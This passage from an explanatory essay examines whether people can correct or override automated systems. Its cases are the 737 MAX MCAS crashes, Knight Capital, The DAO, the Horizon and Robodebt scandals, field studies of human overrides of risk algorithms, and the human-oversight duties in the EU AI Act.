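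Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, published the official account of the crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). In a passage quoted by The Independent, the committee concluded that leaving MCAS out of manuals and training made it hard for the crew to diagnose the problem. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* states that Boeing also rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS.

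Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation of MCAS and respond correctly, and certification practice allowed about four seconds for this. Drivers in the takeover studies took less time on average, but a driver usually only has to brake or steer, while the pilots had to work out which of several alarms mattered. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

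The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised these assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *NTSB raises pilot-overload issue* (2019) reports that Boeing had checked the assumptions by giving highly trained test pilots a single alert for a runaway stabiliser. It had not considered that a faulty sensor would set off other alerts too. In The Daily Herald's *Safety board*, Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, says the combination of alarms "never got evaluated in the simulator". Boeing had therefore not tested whether pilots could identify the fault among the other warnings.

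The previous day, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft on a flight from Bali to Jakarta. An off-duty Lion Air pilot riding in the cockpit helped them troubleshoot. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), the captain used the cut-out switches. When he restored power, the nose-down movements resumed, so he cut it again. The crew then flew to Jakarta by hand.

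They had overridden MCAS without knowing that it existed. The cut-out switches worked like the stop button on the shredder, stopping unwanted electrical movement of the stabiliser whatever its cause. So the fault was survivable, but that doesn't mean an ordinary crew should have coped. The third pilot had no flying duties and could concentrate on the problem. The pilots also knew that mechanics had just worked on the aircraft, and FlightGlobal reports that the Indonesian investigators thought this may have helped.

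The crew was supposed to land as soon as possible but flew on to Jakarta, a decision the investigators called "highly unusual". The captain then reported the speed and altitude warnings, but not the stall warning, the nose-down movements or his use of the switches. According to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, mechanics therefore had no reason to investigate the problems he left out, and the next crew took off with the faulty sensor still in place.

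In the week after the Lion Air crash, Boeing and US regulators began telling airlines how to recognise the failure and reminding them of the cut-out switches. Hollnagel and Dekker's point that nobody had told the crews about the software therefore applies better to Lion Air than to the second crash. On 10 March 2019 the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX also received a false sensor reading, and they did cut power to the stabiliser motor. This stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser further but did not reverse the movement it had already made, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that moves the stabiliser. They restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. The pilots had made their situation worse by leaving the engines at high power, but they had also used the recommended switches and still could not recover.

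The US grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and allowed it to fly again on 18 November 2020, 616 days later and almost 25 months after the first crash. Boeing changed MCAS so that it would activate only if both sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading. It also limited the system's force so that pilots could overcome it with the control column. Designers could have imposed similar limits at the start without knowing how a sensor would fail.

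### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings but agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013).

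Knight's order router received customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. Its code still contained Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted completed trades to determine when to stop. In 2005 programmers moved the counting step to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

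In 2012 Knight added code for a new trading scheme and reused the signal that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. The programmers meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. But a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

When trading opened, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the signal started Power Peg. If a customer wanted 300 shares and the router bought 100 at a time, it should have stopped after three purchases, but without the count it would have kept buying. The server received 212 customer orders and turned them into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight bought billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake and sold billions more that it did not own. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each of those 45 minutes.

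From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error called "Power Peg disabled". The market did not open until 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to prevent the losses. But the emails were not designed as alerts, and the recipients generally did not read such messages.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring program did not show the limit or sound an alarm, and its reports lagged when trading was heavy. The account also combined trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades had come from.

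Knight could have disconnected the router without knowing what was wrong with it. But it had no procedure for deciding when to do this, so staff tried to diagnose the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they rolled back the seven servers that were working correctly by removing the new code. This made the problem worse, because those servers still contained the faulty Power Peg code, and further orders activated it there too.

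Disconnecting the router would have delayed some genuine orders, but the harm from that would probably have been small. If the loss had grown evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. This estimate is rough because the loss also depended on the prices Knight later got for the shares. Wiener's inequality still explains the failure well, because Knight needed more time to understand the fault than it had.

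The SEC argued that having a second technician check the installation might have prevented the incident. An automatic trading limit would have covered more kinds of fault, and Knight already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when a team accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised Knight's habit of preventing only the exact problem that had just occurred.

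### The DAO, a contract nobody could edit

Ethereum is a network of computers that keep a shared public record of who owns its currency, ether. The network also runs programs called smart contracts, which can hold and pay out ether. The DAO was an investment fund written as a smart contract. In the spring of 2016 investors put in about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million.

The DAO's code was public, but nobody could edit it once it was running. Investors could vote to move the money to a new contract after at least two weeks of debate. An investor who disagreed with the others could leave by moving their share into a separate fund called a child DAO.

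An attacker found a fault in the order of the steps for leaving The DAO. The contract checked an investor's balance, paid out the money and only then reduced the balance to zero. The payment could trigger the investor's own program, which could request the money again before the contract reached the last step. If an investor was entitled to 10 ether, the contract would pay 10, receive another request while the balance was still 10, and pay again. After 30 rounds the investor would have 300 ether. Reducing the balance before paying would have prevented this.

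Programmers had discussed this kind of fault before the attack. Five days before it, one of The DAO's creators assured investors that the fault did not put their money at risk. Even if everyone had agreed on a repair that day, the required two-week debate would have delayed it until after the theft.

On 17 June 2016 the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, into a child DAO. People could inspect The DAO almost perfectly. Anyone could watch the transfers on the public record, and programmers soon understood how they worked. But no one had a way to stop the contract or permission to change it, so they could not override or correct it by any ordinary means. By contrast, the Lion Air crew that landed safely could override a system they could not inspect.

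A group of volunteers eventually exploited the same fault to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach. The 3.6 million ether already in the child DAO was harder to recover, but the contract's code kept the attacker from spending it. A new child DAO had to stay open to other investors for 27 days, and its owner then had to pass a proposal, with another waiting period, before taking money out. The designers added these delays to give investors time to join and debate, but the delays also gave everyone else time to respond to the theft.

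People used this time to debate what to do. One plan was to make the network reject transactions involving the stolen ether. Researchers found that this would let attackers overload the network with requests that cost little to send, so the programmers abandoned it. The alternative was a *hard fork*, a change to Ethereum's rules that users had to adopt by installing new software. It would move The DAO's ether to a contract from which investors could claim refunds.

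Opponents of the fork argued that the promise of a smart contract was that nobody could reverse its results, and that a bad outcome did not justify breaking this promise. Supporters thought that the community should not let a programming error determine who owned so much of its currency. A poll came out in favour of the fork, although the voters held only a small share of all ether.

The fork took place on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. Most users adopted it, and investors could recover their money. A minority kept the old rules and record, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the stolen coins. Anyone who had held ether before the fork had coins on both networks afterward.

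The correction therefore depended on persuading thousands of people to change the system on which the contract ran. A waiting period before the money could leave gave them time to do this, but the waiting period for changes would have delayed a repair. A designer who wants people to be able to intervene may need to delay harmful actions more than repairs, which is difficult if the system can't tell them apart.

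### What accident investigations cannot measure

Investigators examine the cases in which people failed to override the system, so they can show how override fails but not how often. Suppose crews deal with 990 of 1,000 dangerous faults and the other ten lead to accidents. Investigators who studied only the accidents would find that people had failed to prevent the harm every time, and they would find the same if crews had dealt with only 500 of the faults.

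The records needed to tell the two situations apart are often poor. Leveson and Turner cite US government auditors, who found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions involving medical devices in hospitals. At the University of Chicago, the Therac-20 had been blowing fuses ever since the centre acquired it, but nobody recognised the cause until Borger heard about the Tyler accidents.

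The accounts of the failures are incomplete too. Leveson and Turner could not interview the Therac-25's programmer or learn much about how AECL had developed the software, and nobody established which errors caused the first three overdoses. The SEC's account of Knight Capital comes from a settlement, so no court tested it. Investigators also know how each case ended, so they can pick out the important warning more easily than people could at the time.

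These four cases disprove the claim that people can always correct a system that follows its code, but they are too few and too unusual to show that people rarely can. Successful overrides seldom leave as detailed a record as accidents do. Investigators reconstructed the override on the Lion Air flight from Bali because the same aircraft crashed the next day.

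## Public inquiries into the Horizon and Robodebt systems

The pilots of the 737 MAX and the staff of Knight Capital ran out of time, but people had years to correct the automated public systems behind two scandals: Horizon, the accounting system of the British Post Office, and Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments. People had written the rules of both systems, and anyone with the right records could find their faults. Even so, courts convicted people based on Horizon's figures for 16 years, and the Australian government relied on Robodebt's central rule for more than four.

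### A Horizon fault that multiplied cash

Post Office branches used Horizon, a system supplied and maintained by Fujitsu, from late 1999. Sub-postmasters, who run branches under contract, recorded sales and cash in it. At the end of each accounting period, Horizon calculated how much money the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office generally expected the sub-postmaster to make up the difference, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting.

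One well-documented fault is named after Dalmellington, the branch where it came to light in 2015. Peter Fraser, the judge who heard the sub-postmasters' case against the Post Office, explains it in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019). Some sub-postmasters also run an "outreach" service, such as a mobile van or a counter in a village hall, and move cash to it in barcoded pouches. The sub-postmaster at Dalmellington wanted to move £8,000.

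The trouble began when Horizon forced a user to log out. The log-out script should have closed another script, which ran at log-on, but left it on a list of unfinished tasks. When the user logged back in and made the transfer, Horizon recorded it and checked the list to see whether everything was complete. Because the list wasn't empty, the program treated the transfer as unfinished. The delivery screen stayed up with the Enter key still active, and each press recorded the same transfer again. The sub-postmaster pressed it three more times:

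*4 × £8,000 = £32,000*

Only £8,000 had moved, so £24,000 of the cash in the accounts didn't exist. The records looked exactly as they would if somebody had carelessly entered the same pouch four times.

Fujitsu later found 112 possible cases between 2010 and 2015. In 108 of them, the sub-postmaster had reversed the duplicate or the Post Office had adjusted the accounts, but the fault stayed in the program. Fujitsu's investigation lists fixes in April 2010 and January 2011. Cases fell from 65 in 2010 to six in 2011, but there were 16 in 2015. Fraser accepted that neither company knew it was a bug before late 2015, and the last fix followed in January 2016. On the evidence before the court, no sub-postmaster paid for a Dalmellington shortfall, so this bug shows how a fault could stay hidden but doesn't explain the convictions.

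Another bug shows that engineers could find a cause quickly once somebody asked them to. Figures that Horizon should have deleted at the end of 2010 reappeared in some branches' accounts a year later, and one branch's accounts were wrong by £9,799.88. Two branches told the Post Office, which wrote off the amounts without asking Fujitsu to investigate. The figures came back the following year. One branch's report reached Fujitsu on 25 February 2013, and its engineers knew the cause by 28 February.

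These were two of many. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists 29 entries spanning 1999 to 2018, though several had no effect on branch accounts.

### What sub-postmasters could see

A fault in 2010 could make a discrepancy vanish from a branch's screen while leaving it in the central accounts. This happened when a sub-postmaster with a discrepancy started to close the accounts, cancelled, and then closed them in the same session. Horizon gave no explicit warning. *Second joint statement of Jason Coyne and Dr Robert Worden*, by the two sides' computing experts, put the number of branches affected at about 60.

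Sub-postmasters who could see a shortfall usually couldn't see its cause. Branches kept transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60, and sub-postmasters who wanted to study them could print them on till rolls. In court, a Post Office witness used the size of the courtroom to show how long the roll for one busy day would be. Only Fujitsu's audit data recorded keystrokes. The Post Office had to request these data from Fujitsu, which had a scale of charges for requests, and it often suspended people without looking at the data. It also relied on Fujitsu to tell it whether a bug had caused a shortfall.

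Fujitsu's staff often knew more about Horizon's faults than they passed on. In February 2006, one of them wrote that a fault duplicating transfers within a branch had "been around for years" and affected several sites in most weeks. As far as Fraser could tell, nobody had told the sub-postmasters about it.

Fujitsu staff could also insert, edit or delete transactions from outside the branch, and sub-postmasters could neither see nor direct what they did. An inserted transaction could look as though the sub-postmaster had made it. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence that he had done this. Fujitsu's witnesses denied in writing that it was possible, then conceded shortly before the trial that he was right. The experts agreed that Fujitsu needed remote access to support Horizon. But Fujitsu kept no proper logs of how its staff used their most powerful forms of access, so nobody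 could prove from the accounts who had entered what.

### The presumption that computers work properly

A sub-postmaster on trial also faced a rule of evidence that made Horizon's records harder to challenge. From the mid-1980s, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer's records had to show that it had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, and the courts returned to a common-law presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts assume a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable.

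This is unfair in practice because the defence would struggle to get the evidence. A sub-postmaster could say that the figures were wrong, but Fujitsu held the records of known bugs. Someone who didn't know that a bug existed could hardly ask for the documents about it.

The presumption can also lead courts to rely on the system's general reliability when they need to know how often a shortfall comes from a bug. Suppose that 10,000 branches close their accounts every month, which makes 120,000 sets of accounts a year, and that the software creates a false shortfall in one set out of 2,000. The software gets 99.95% of the accounts right but still produces 60 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 60, bugs cause half of the shortfalls that reach an investigator. At the trial, the Post Office's barrister suggested that a sub-postmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than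 to lose money through a bug in Horizon. Coyne, the sub-postmasters' expert, disagreed, and so did the judge.

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption. Probable Futures, a research project that made a submission, considers the presumption outdated, along with the 1984 rule, whose restoration would be the obvious reform. It notes that the justice system now uses models whose outputs are probabilities. A prosecutor might prove that such a model is running as intended without proving that its answer is right. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform after the consultation had closed. In 2026, after the government that issued the call for evidence had left office, the official page still listed the call as closed, with no outcome, so the presumption that the Horizon scandal discredited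 appears to remain in force.

### The 2019 judgment and the inquiry's findings

A group of 555 sub-postmasters took the Post Office to court. In December 2019, High Court judge Fraser ruled in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* that bugs in Horizon had repeatedly caused false shortfalls. He found that the first version, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust". The reliability of its online successor was questionable, and only the version introduced in 2017 was relatively robust. The judgment dealt with the system in general and did not decide what had caused any one person's losses.

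Fraser's account of the Post Office's attitude is more useful here than his list of bugs. One sub-postmaster moved £2,000 between two terminals and saw it disappear. He had trained other sub-postmasters for the Post Office, but it still told him, in effect, that this could not happen to someone who followed the procedure. The High Court called this attitude "institutional obstinacy" and compared it to maintaining that the earth is flat.

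Some of the discrepancies that the Post Office blamed on careless sub-postmasters came from the system's design. Lottery terminals ran on a separate computer system with no electronic link to Horizon, and the two sets of accounts often disagreed. The corrections came to about £22.8 million in 2007 and fell below £1 million in 2012, the year the Post Office automated the transfer. They had already dropped a good deal by then, so automation doesn't explain the whole fall, but greater care by sub-postmasters is unlikely to explain such a large change in five years.

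According to the judgment, the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, read an article about the Dalmellington error on 1 July 2016 and asked for a report that answered the article point by point. A senior colleague asked for an urgent review, but later that day told the recipients to "stand down". The same month, the board approved a strategy based on the view that the company's IT was not fit for purpose, while its solicitors told the claimants in writing that human error or dishonesty was the most likely cause of shortfalls. Nobody explained the reversal to the court, and the Post Office had blacked out much of the email chain.

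The Court of Appeal began to overturn convictions in large numbers in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. Wyn Williams, a retired judge who led a public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He put the number of people convicted at about 1,000, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted, and that about 236 went to prison. Williams thought there was a real possibility that 13 suicides were connected to Horizon. He found that some senior people at the Post Office knew the original system could make errors, and that Fujitsu employees knew about its bugs.

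That volume dealt with the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation, and left the question of who was to blame for later. A volume on blame does not seem to have appeared by mid-October 2026, when the government updated *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (Cabinet Office, 2026), its tracker of the inquiry's recommendations. More than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion by the end of September 2026, according to *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

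### Robodebt's averaging rule

People could find the error in Robodebt without the kind of audit data that Fujitsu held for Horizon. Australia calculates unemployment and student benefits each fortnight, based partly on what the person earned in that fortnight. But employers gave the tax office a total for each worker's pay over the year, or over the part of the year the worker was employed. The scheme compared these totals with the earnings people had reported when claiming benefits. If the figures disagreed and the person didn't supply details for each fortnight, the program divided the employer's total evenly over the whole period.

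Take a casual shop worker who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. The shop then has no shifts for her, and she claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting that she has earned nothing. The shop keeps her on its books, so the tax office sees a single sum for the whole year:

*13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000*

*A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight*

The program now treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefit, so her truthful reports look false. In a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is A$530 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Earnings of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450, leaving A$80. The program calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, and she gets a demand for A$5,850 that she does not owe.

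The average would have been exactly right for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but many people on benefit don't have steady earnings. Averaging could even favour a cheat. Someone who secretly claimed benefit during the 13 fortnights at A$2,000 was entitled to nothing, but under averaging they would have kept A$80 for each fortnight.

The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had used averages before, but its staff had usually checked a discrepancy first, for example by asking the employer for pay records. Robodebt moved this work to recipients, who had to find payslips that might be several years old. Before Robodebt, the department had dealt with about 20,000 discrepancies a year, but in late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

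### Warnings about Robodebt

The scheme started as a pilot in July 2015 and went online the following year. In December 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, had advised that debts based on averages might not be consistent with the legislation, because the law required earnings to be assessed for each fortnight and an average couldn't show what a person had earned in a particular one. The proposal that went to ministers nevertheless stated that no change in the law was necessary.

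The warnings continued after the letters went out. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told senior officials that the scheme was raising false debts. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. As with the Dalmellington bug, officials corrected only individual results. The department accepted Carney's decision for the person concerned but kept averaging for everyone else. It didn't appeal to the level of the tribunal that published its decisions.

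In August 2018 an outside law firm also advised that averaging was unlawful, and the Department of Social Services left the advice in draft. The Solicitor-General reached the same conclusion in September 2019. Two months later the government stopped raising debts from averages alone and conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2021 the court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

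A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" and that officials had shown remarkably little interest in whether it was lawful. It also found that the two departments had misled the ombudsman who examined the scheme in 2017, and that Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the scheme was proposed, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects that finding.

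### Hidden bugs and a simple rule

Sub-postmasters harmed by Horizon's faults saw totals that were too high and had no way to trace them through the program. Robodebt's rule was not secret, and it was simple enough for a schoolchild to check. The program also did what its designers intended. Robodebt still was not corrected within weeks, which suggests that secrecy and complexity were not the whole problem at the Post Office.

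In both cases, the people who saw the error had no authority to correct the system. The sub-postmasters couldn't change Horizon, and neither Taylor nor Carney could change the averaging rule. The people who had that authority had reasons to resist the evidence. For the Post Office, admitting that Horizon was unreliable would have cast doubt on years of prosecutions, and for the Australian government, giving up averaging meant giving up savings it had already announced. The Post Office has a partial excuse, because Fujitsu sometimes gave it false technical information, whereas the Australian departments had correct legal advice from the start.

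Adding people to the process is not enough to ensure that errors are caught. Robodebt failed partly because it removed the official who used to check the figures, but each Horizon prosecution involved auditors, investigators and lawyers, and often a judge and jury. Most of these people started from Horizon's figure and asked what the sub-postmaster had done with the money.

Neither Horizon nor Robodebt prevented people from correcting it, which is an important difference from the Therac-25 or The DAO. Fujitsu's engineers fixed bugs once they understood them, Horizon did become fairly robust, and the Australian government stopped using averaging as soon as it decided to. But correction depended on institutions being willing to believe that their systems were wrong, and the ability to change the code did little to help people who went to prison in the meantime.

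### The evidence public inquiries can gather

Inquiries are good at establishing who knew what, and when. The Horizon inquiry heard 298 witnesses in person over 226 days. One 16-week phase produced two million pages of evidence, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal*. Emails and bug reports written at the time are more reliable than the memories of people protecting their reputations. Without those records, nobody outside the Post Office would have learned about the order to stand down.

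These inquiries have limited powers. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that Williams couldn't compel Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's former head of legal affairs, to give oral evidence because she lives in Australia. An inquiry also can't convict anyone. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that by May 2026 the police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution, and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028.

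Like accident investigations, inquiries can't show how typical their cases are, but the Horizon trial produced one comparison with other systems. In many of the disputed years, the Post Office issued more than 100,000 corrections to branch accounts, and Coyne testified that even the improved system needed far more corrections than comparable systems in banking and finance. But a correction can follow a typing mistake as well as a bug, and Fujitsu hadn't kept the records needed to distinguish them.

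In October 2026 the British government announced an independent investigation of the software that Post Office branches used before Horizon. The government already pays compensation to users of one such program, Capture. A second faulty program would show that Horizon was not an isolated failure at the Post Office, but it would provide little evidence about other organisations' software.

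## Field studies of people overruling algorithms, and the laws that require it

The sub-postmasters and the critics of Robodebt could see errors but had no authority over the systems that made them. Many bail judges, parole officers and child-welfare workers can overrule a computer's recommendation as part of their ordinary work. European law relies on people like them to catch a system's mistakes. This only helps if they overrule the system when it is wrong and not when it is right.

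### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a model trained on past calls has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. The model estimates how likely it is that the authorities will later remove the child from home, or that someone will call about the child again. If the removal score is 18 or more, staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

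De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what staff did when this tool went wrong. Some database queries had returned zeros instead of the real figures, so a family with a long record could look as if it had none. The researchers recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with the scores on the screen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, and left out calls the law required staff to investigate.

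Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. If they had simply followed the screen, calls with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated, whatever their correct score. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. When the screen wrongly displayed an instruction to get a supervisor's approval before turning a call away, they investigated 57% of the calls, compared with 66% of all calls with that instruction.

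Staff had taken the tool into account. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the calls whose correct removal score was 18 or more, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

The correct score is only the model's estimate, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that staff were right about the child. The home visits that followed are better evidence. Among investigated families in the 11 to 15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, and for 15% of the others.

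De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff heard the call, could open the family's records themselves and had learned to do the job without a score. People hired later might do worse. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones. Staff overrode many wrong scores but apparently did not discover the fault that caused them, which continued until somebody corrected it.

### Bail judges who overruled a working algorithm

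*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the best-known evidence against human overrides. It covers 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points formula scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended detaining the 16% with the highest risk of a new arrest. The judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

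A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one because she releases fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 830 of 1,000 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 830 with the lowest scores. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if strict judges had released similar defendants they detained.

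On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 more people missing court or getting arrested for every 1,000 released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% could have done better by flipping a coin. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90–10 split in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025, but 10% of 62 judges is only about six people.

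The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warnings from the pretrial services officer. They also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and the worse judges on demographic factors such as race.

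These judges had little chance to learn anything from information the algorithm did not have. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges rarely asked the defendant a question.

### Why some overrides help

The results of a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, were more favourable to human judgement. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 arrests. A random process determined whether the judge saw the recommendation of a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, before deciding whether to require cash bail.

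Randomising lets researchers compare error rates without knowing how defendants who were asked for bail would have behaved if released without it. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number, N, in each would behave well if released without bail. If the judge releases 700 of those N without bail in one group and 720 in the other, the wrong demands for bail number N − 700 and N − 720. The first group has 20 more, whatever N is.

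Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with the tool in about 76% of cases instead of 70%, but it did not significantly change the error rate. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it was harsher. In the cases the judge decided without the tool, the judge required cash bail 25% of the time, and the tool would have required it 36.5% of the time. The trial gave no clear evidence that the judge chose the right recommendations to overrule.

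This result seems to contradict Angelova's because the two studies measured performance differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool at its own cut-off, so recommending too often that defendants post bail counted against it. Angelova and colleagues moved the cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so only the ranking of defendants mattered. A tool can rank people well and still be too harsh. An agency might then do better to move the cut-off than to rely on judges to correct the recommendations one by one.

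*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, finds that judges often overrule algorithms and show little sign of over-reliance. It cites a study of sentencing by Stevenson and Doleac in which the recommendations had less influence over time. Laboratory experiments on automation bias would suggest the opposite. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that such experiments mostly involve diagnosis, where a checkable right answer already exists. A prediction about a person's future can't be checked when it is made, and people who see a predictive tool make mistakes tend to stop trusting it.

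The hotline staff and the bail judges also faced different kinds of error. The hotline's tool had malfunctioned, and staff could use a family's records to spot a wrong score. The bail algorithm was working as intended, so a judge could improve on it only by predicting better. People may therefore be fairly good at catching malfunctions even if they can't improve on an algorithm that works as intended.

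Extra information can help with both. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied college advisers at Georgia State University who received computer alerts about struggling students. The advisers logged 5,269 meetings in a trial with 1,037 students. The researchers tested whether the advisers' actions were related to students' later results in ways that data available to an algorithm couldn't explain. From this they estimate that about two thirds of the interventions plausibly drew on something else the adviser knew, such as a student's money troubles. Passing the test doesn't prove that the help worked. The programme raised graduation rates at Georgia State, but none of the other ten institutions in the wider trial showed a significant benefit.

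Feedback is probably the third reason for the difference. If a judge detains a harmless defendant, nothing happens to reveal the mistake, but if she releases a dangerous one, the mistake may be in the news. At the hotline, a home visit can show that an investigation was unnecessary. None of these studies varied the feedback people received, so its effect is an inference.

Some overrides are hard to score as right or wrong. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 parole cases in Georgia that were close to the cut-offs between supervision levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended in 1,254 cases and lighter supervision in 941. The researchers conclude that the stricter overrides reduced reoffending and that the lighter ones had no significant effect. But closer supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone, so the result doesn't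 show that officers had spotted the people whose risk the algorithm underestimated.

People may also knowingly let a poor recommendation stand. In Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, a mathematical model gives a caseworker a limited number of overrides. Suppose she has one left and two cases to go. The default is already best in half of all cases, and in the other half an override gains 8 points on average. Saving the override for the last case is then worth:

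*½ × 0 + ½ × 8 = 4 points*

She should use it now only if it gains at least 4 points, so she should accept a recommendation she knows is 3 points worse than the alternative.

Records from homelessness services in St. Louis fit the idea that scarcity affects when people use discretion. Caseworkers departed from the usual rule in favour of a scarce type of housing more often when people had recently moved out and freed places. Overall, they departed from the rule most often on Mondays and early in the financial year, possibly because of staffing patterns. Pokharel and colleagues had to infer the usual rule from past decisions, so their findings are evidence about discretion in general, not about overruling a computer.

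### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
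- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisations must also suspend the system if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

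Article 14 therefore covers inspection and override. Other articles make the provider mainly responsible for correcting a faulty system. Even with every power on the list, a hotline worker could only have reported the database queries.

The duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own safety laws. They were due to apply from August 2026, and many guides still give that date, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). So there is no evidence yet of how Article 14 works in practice.

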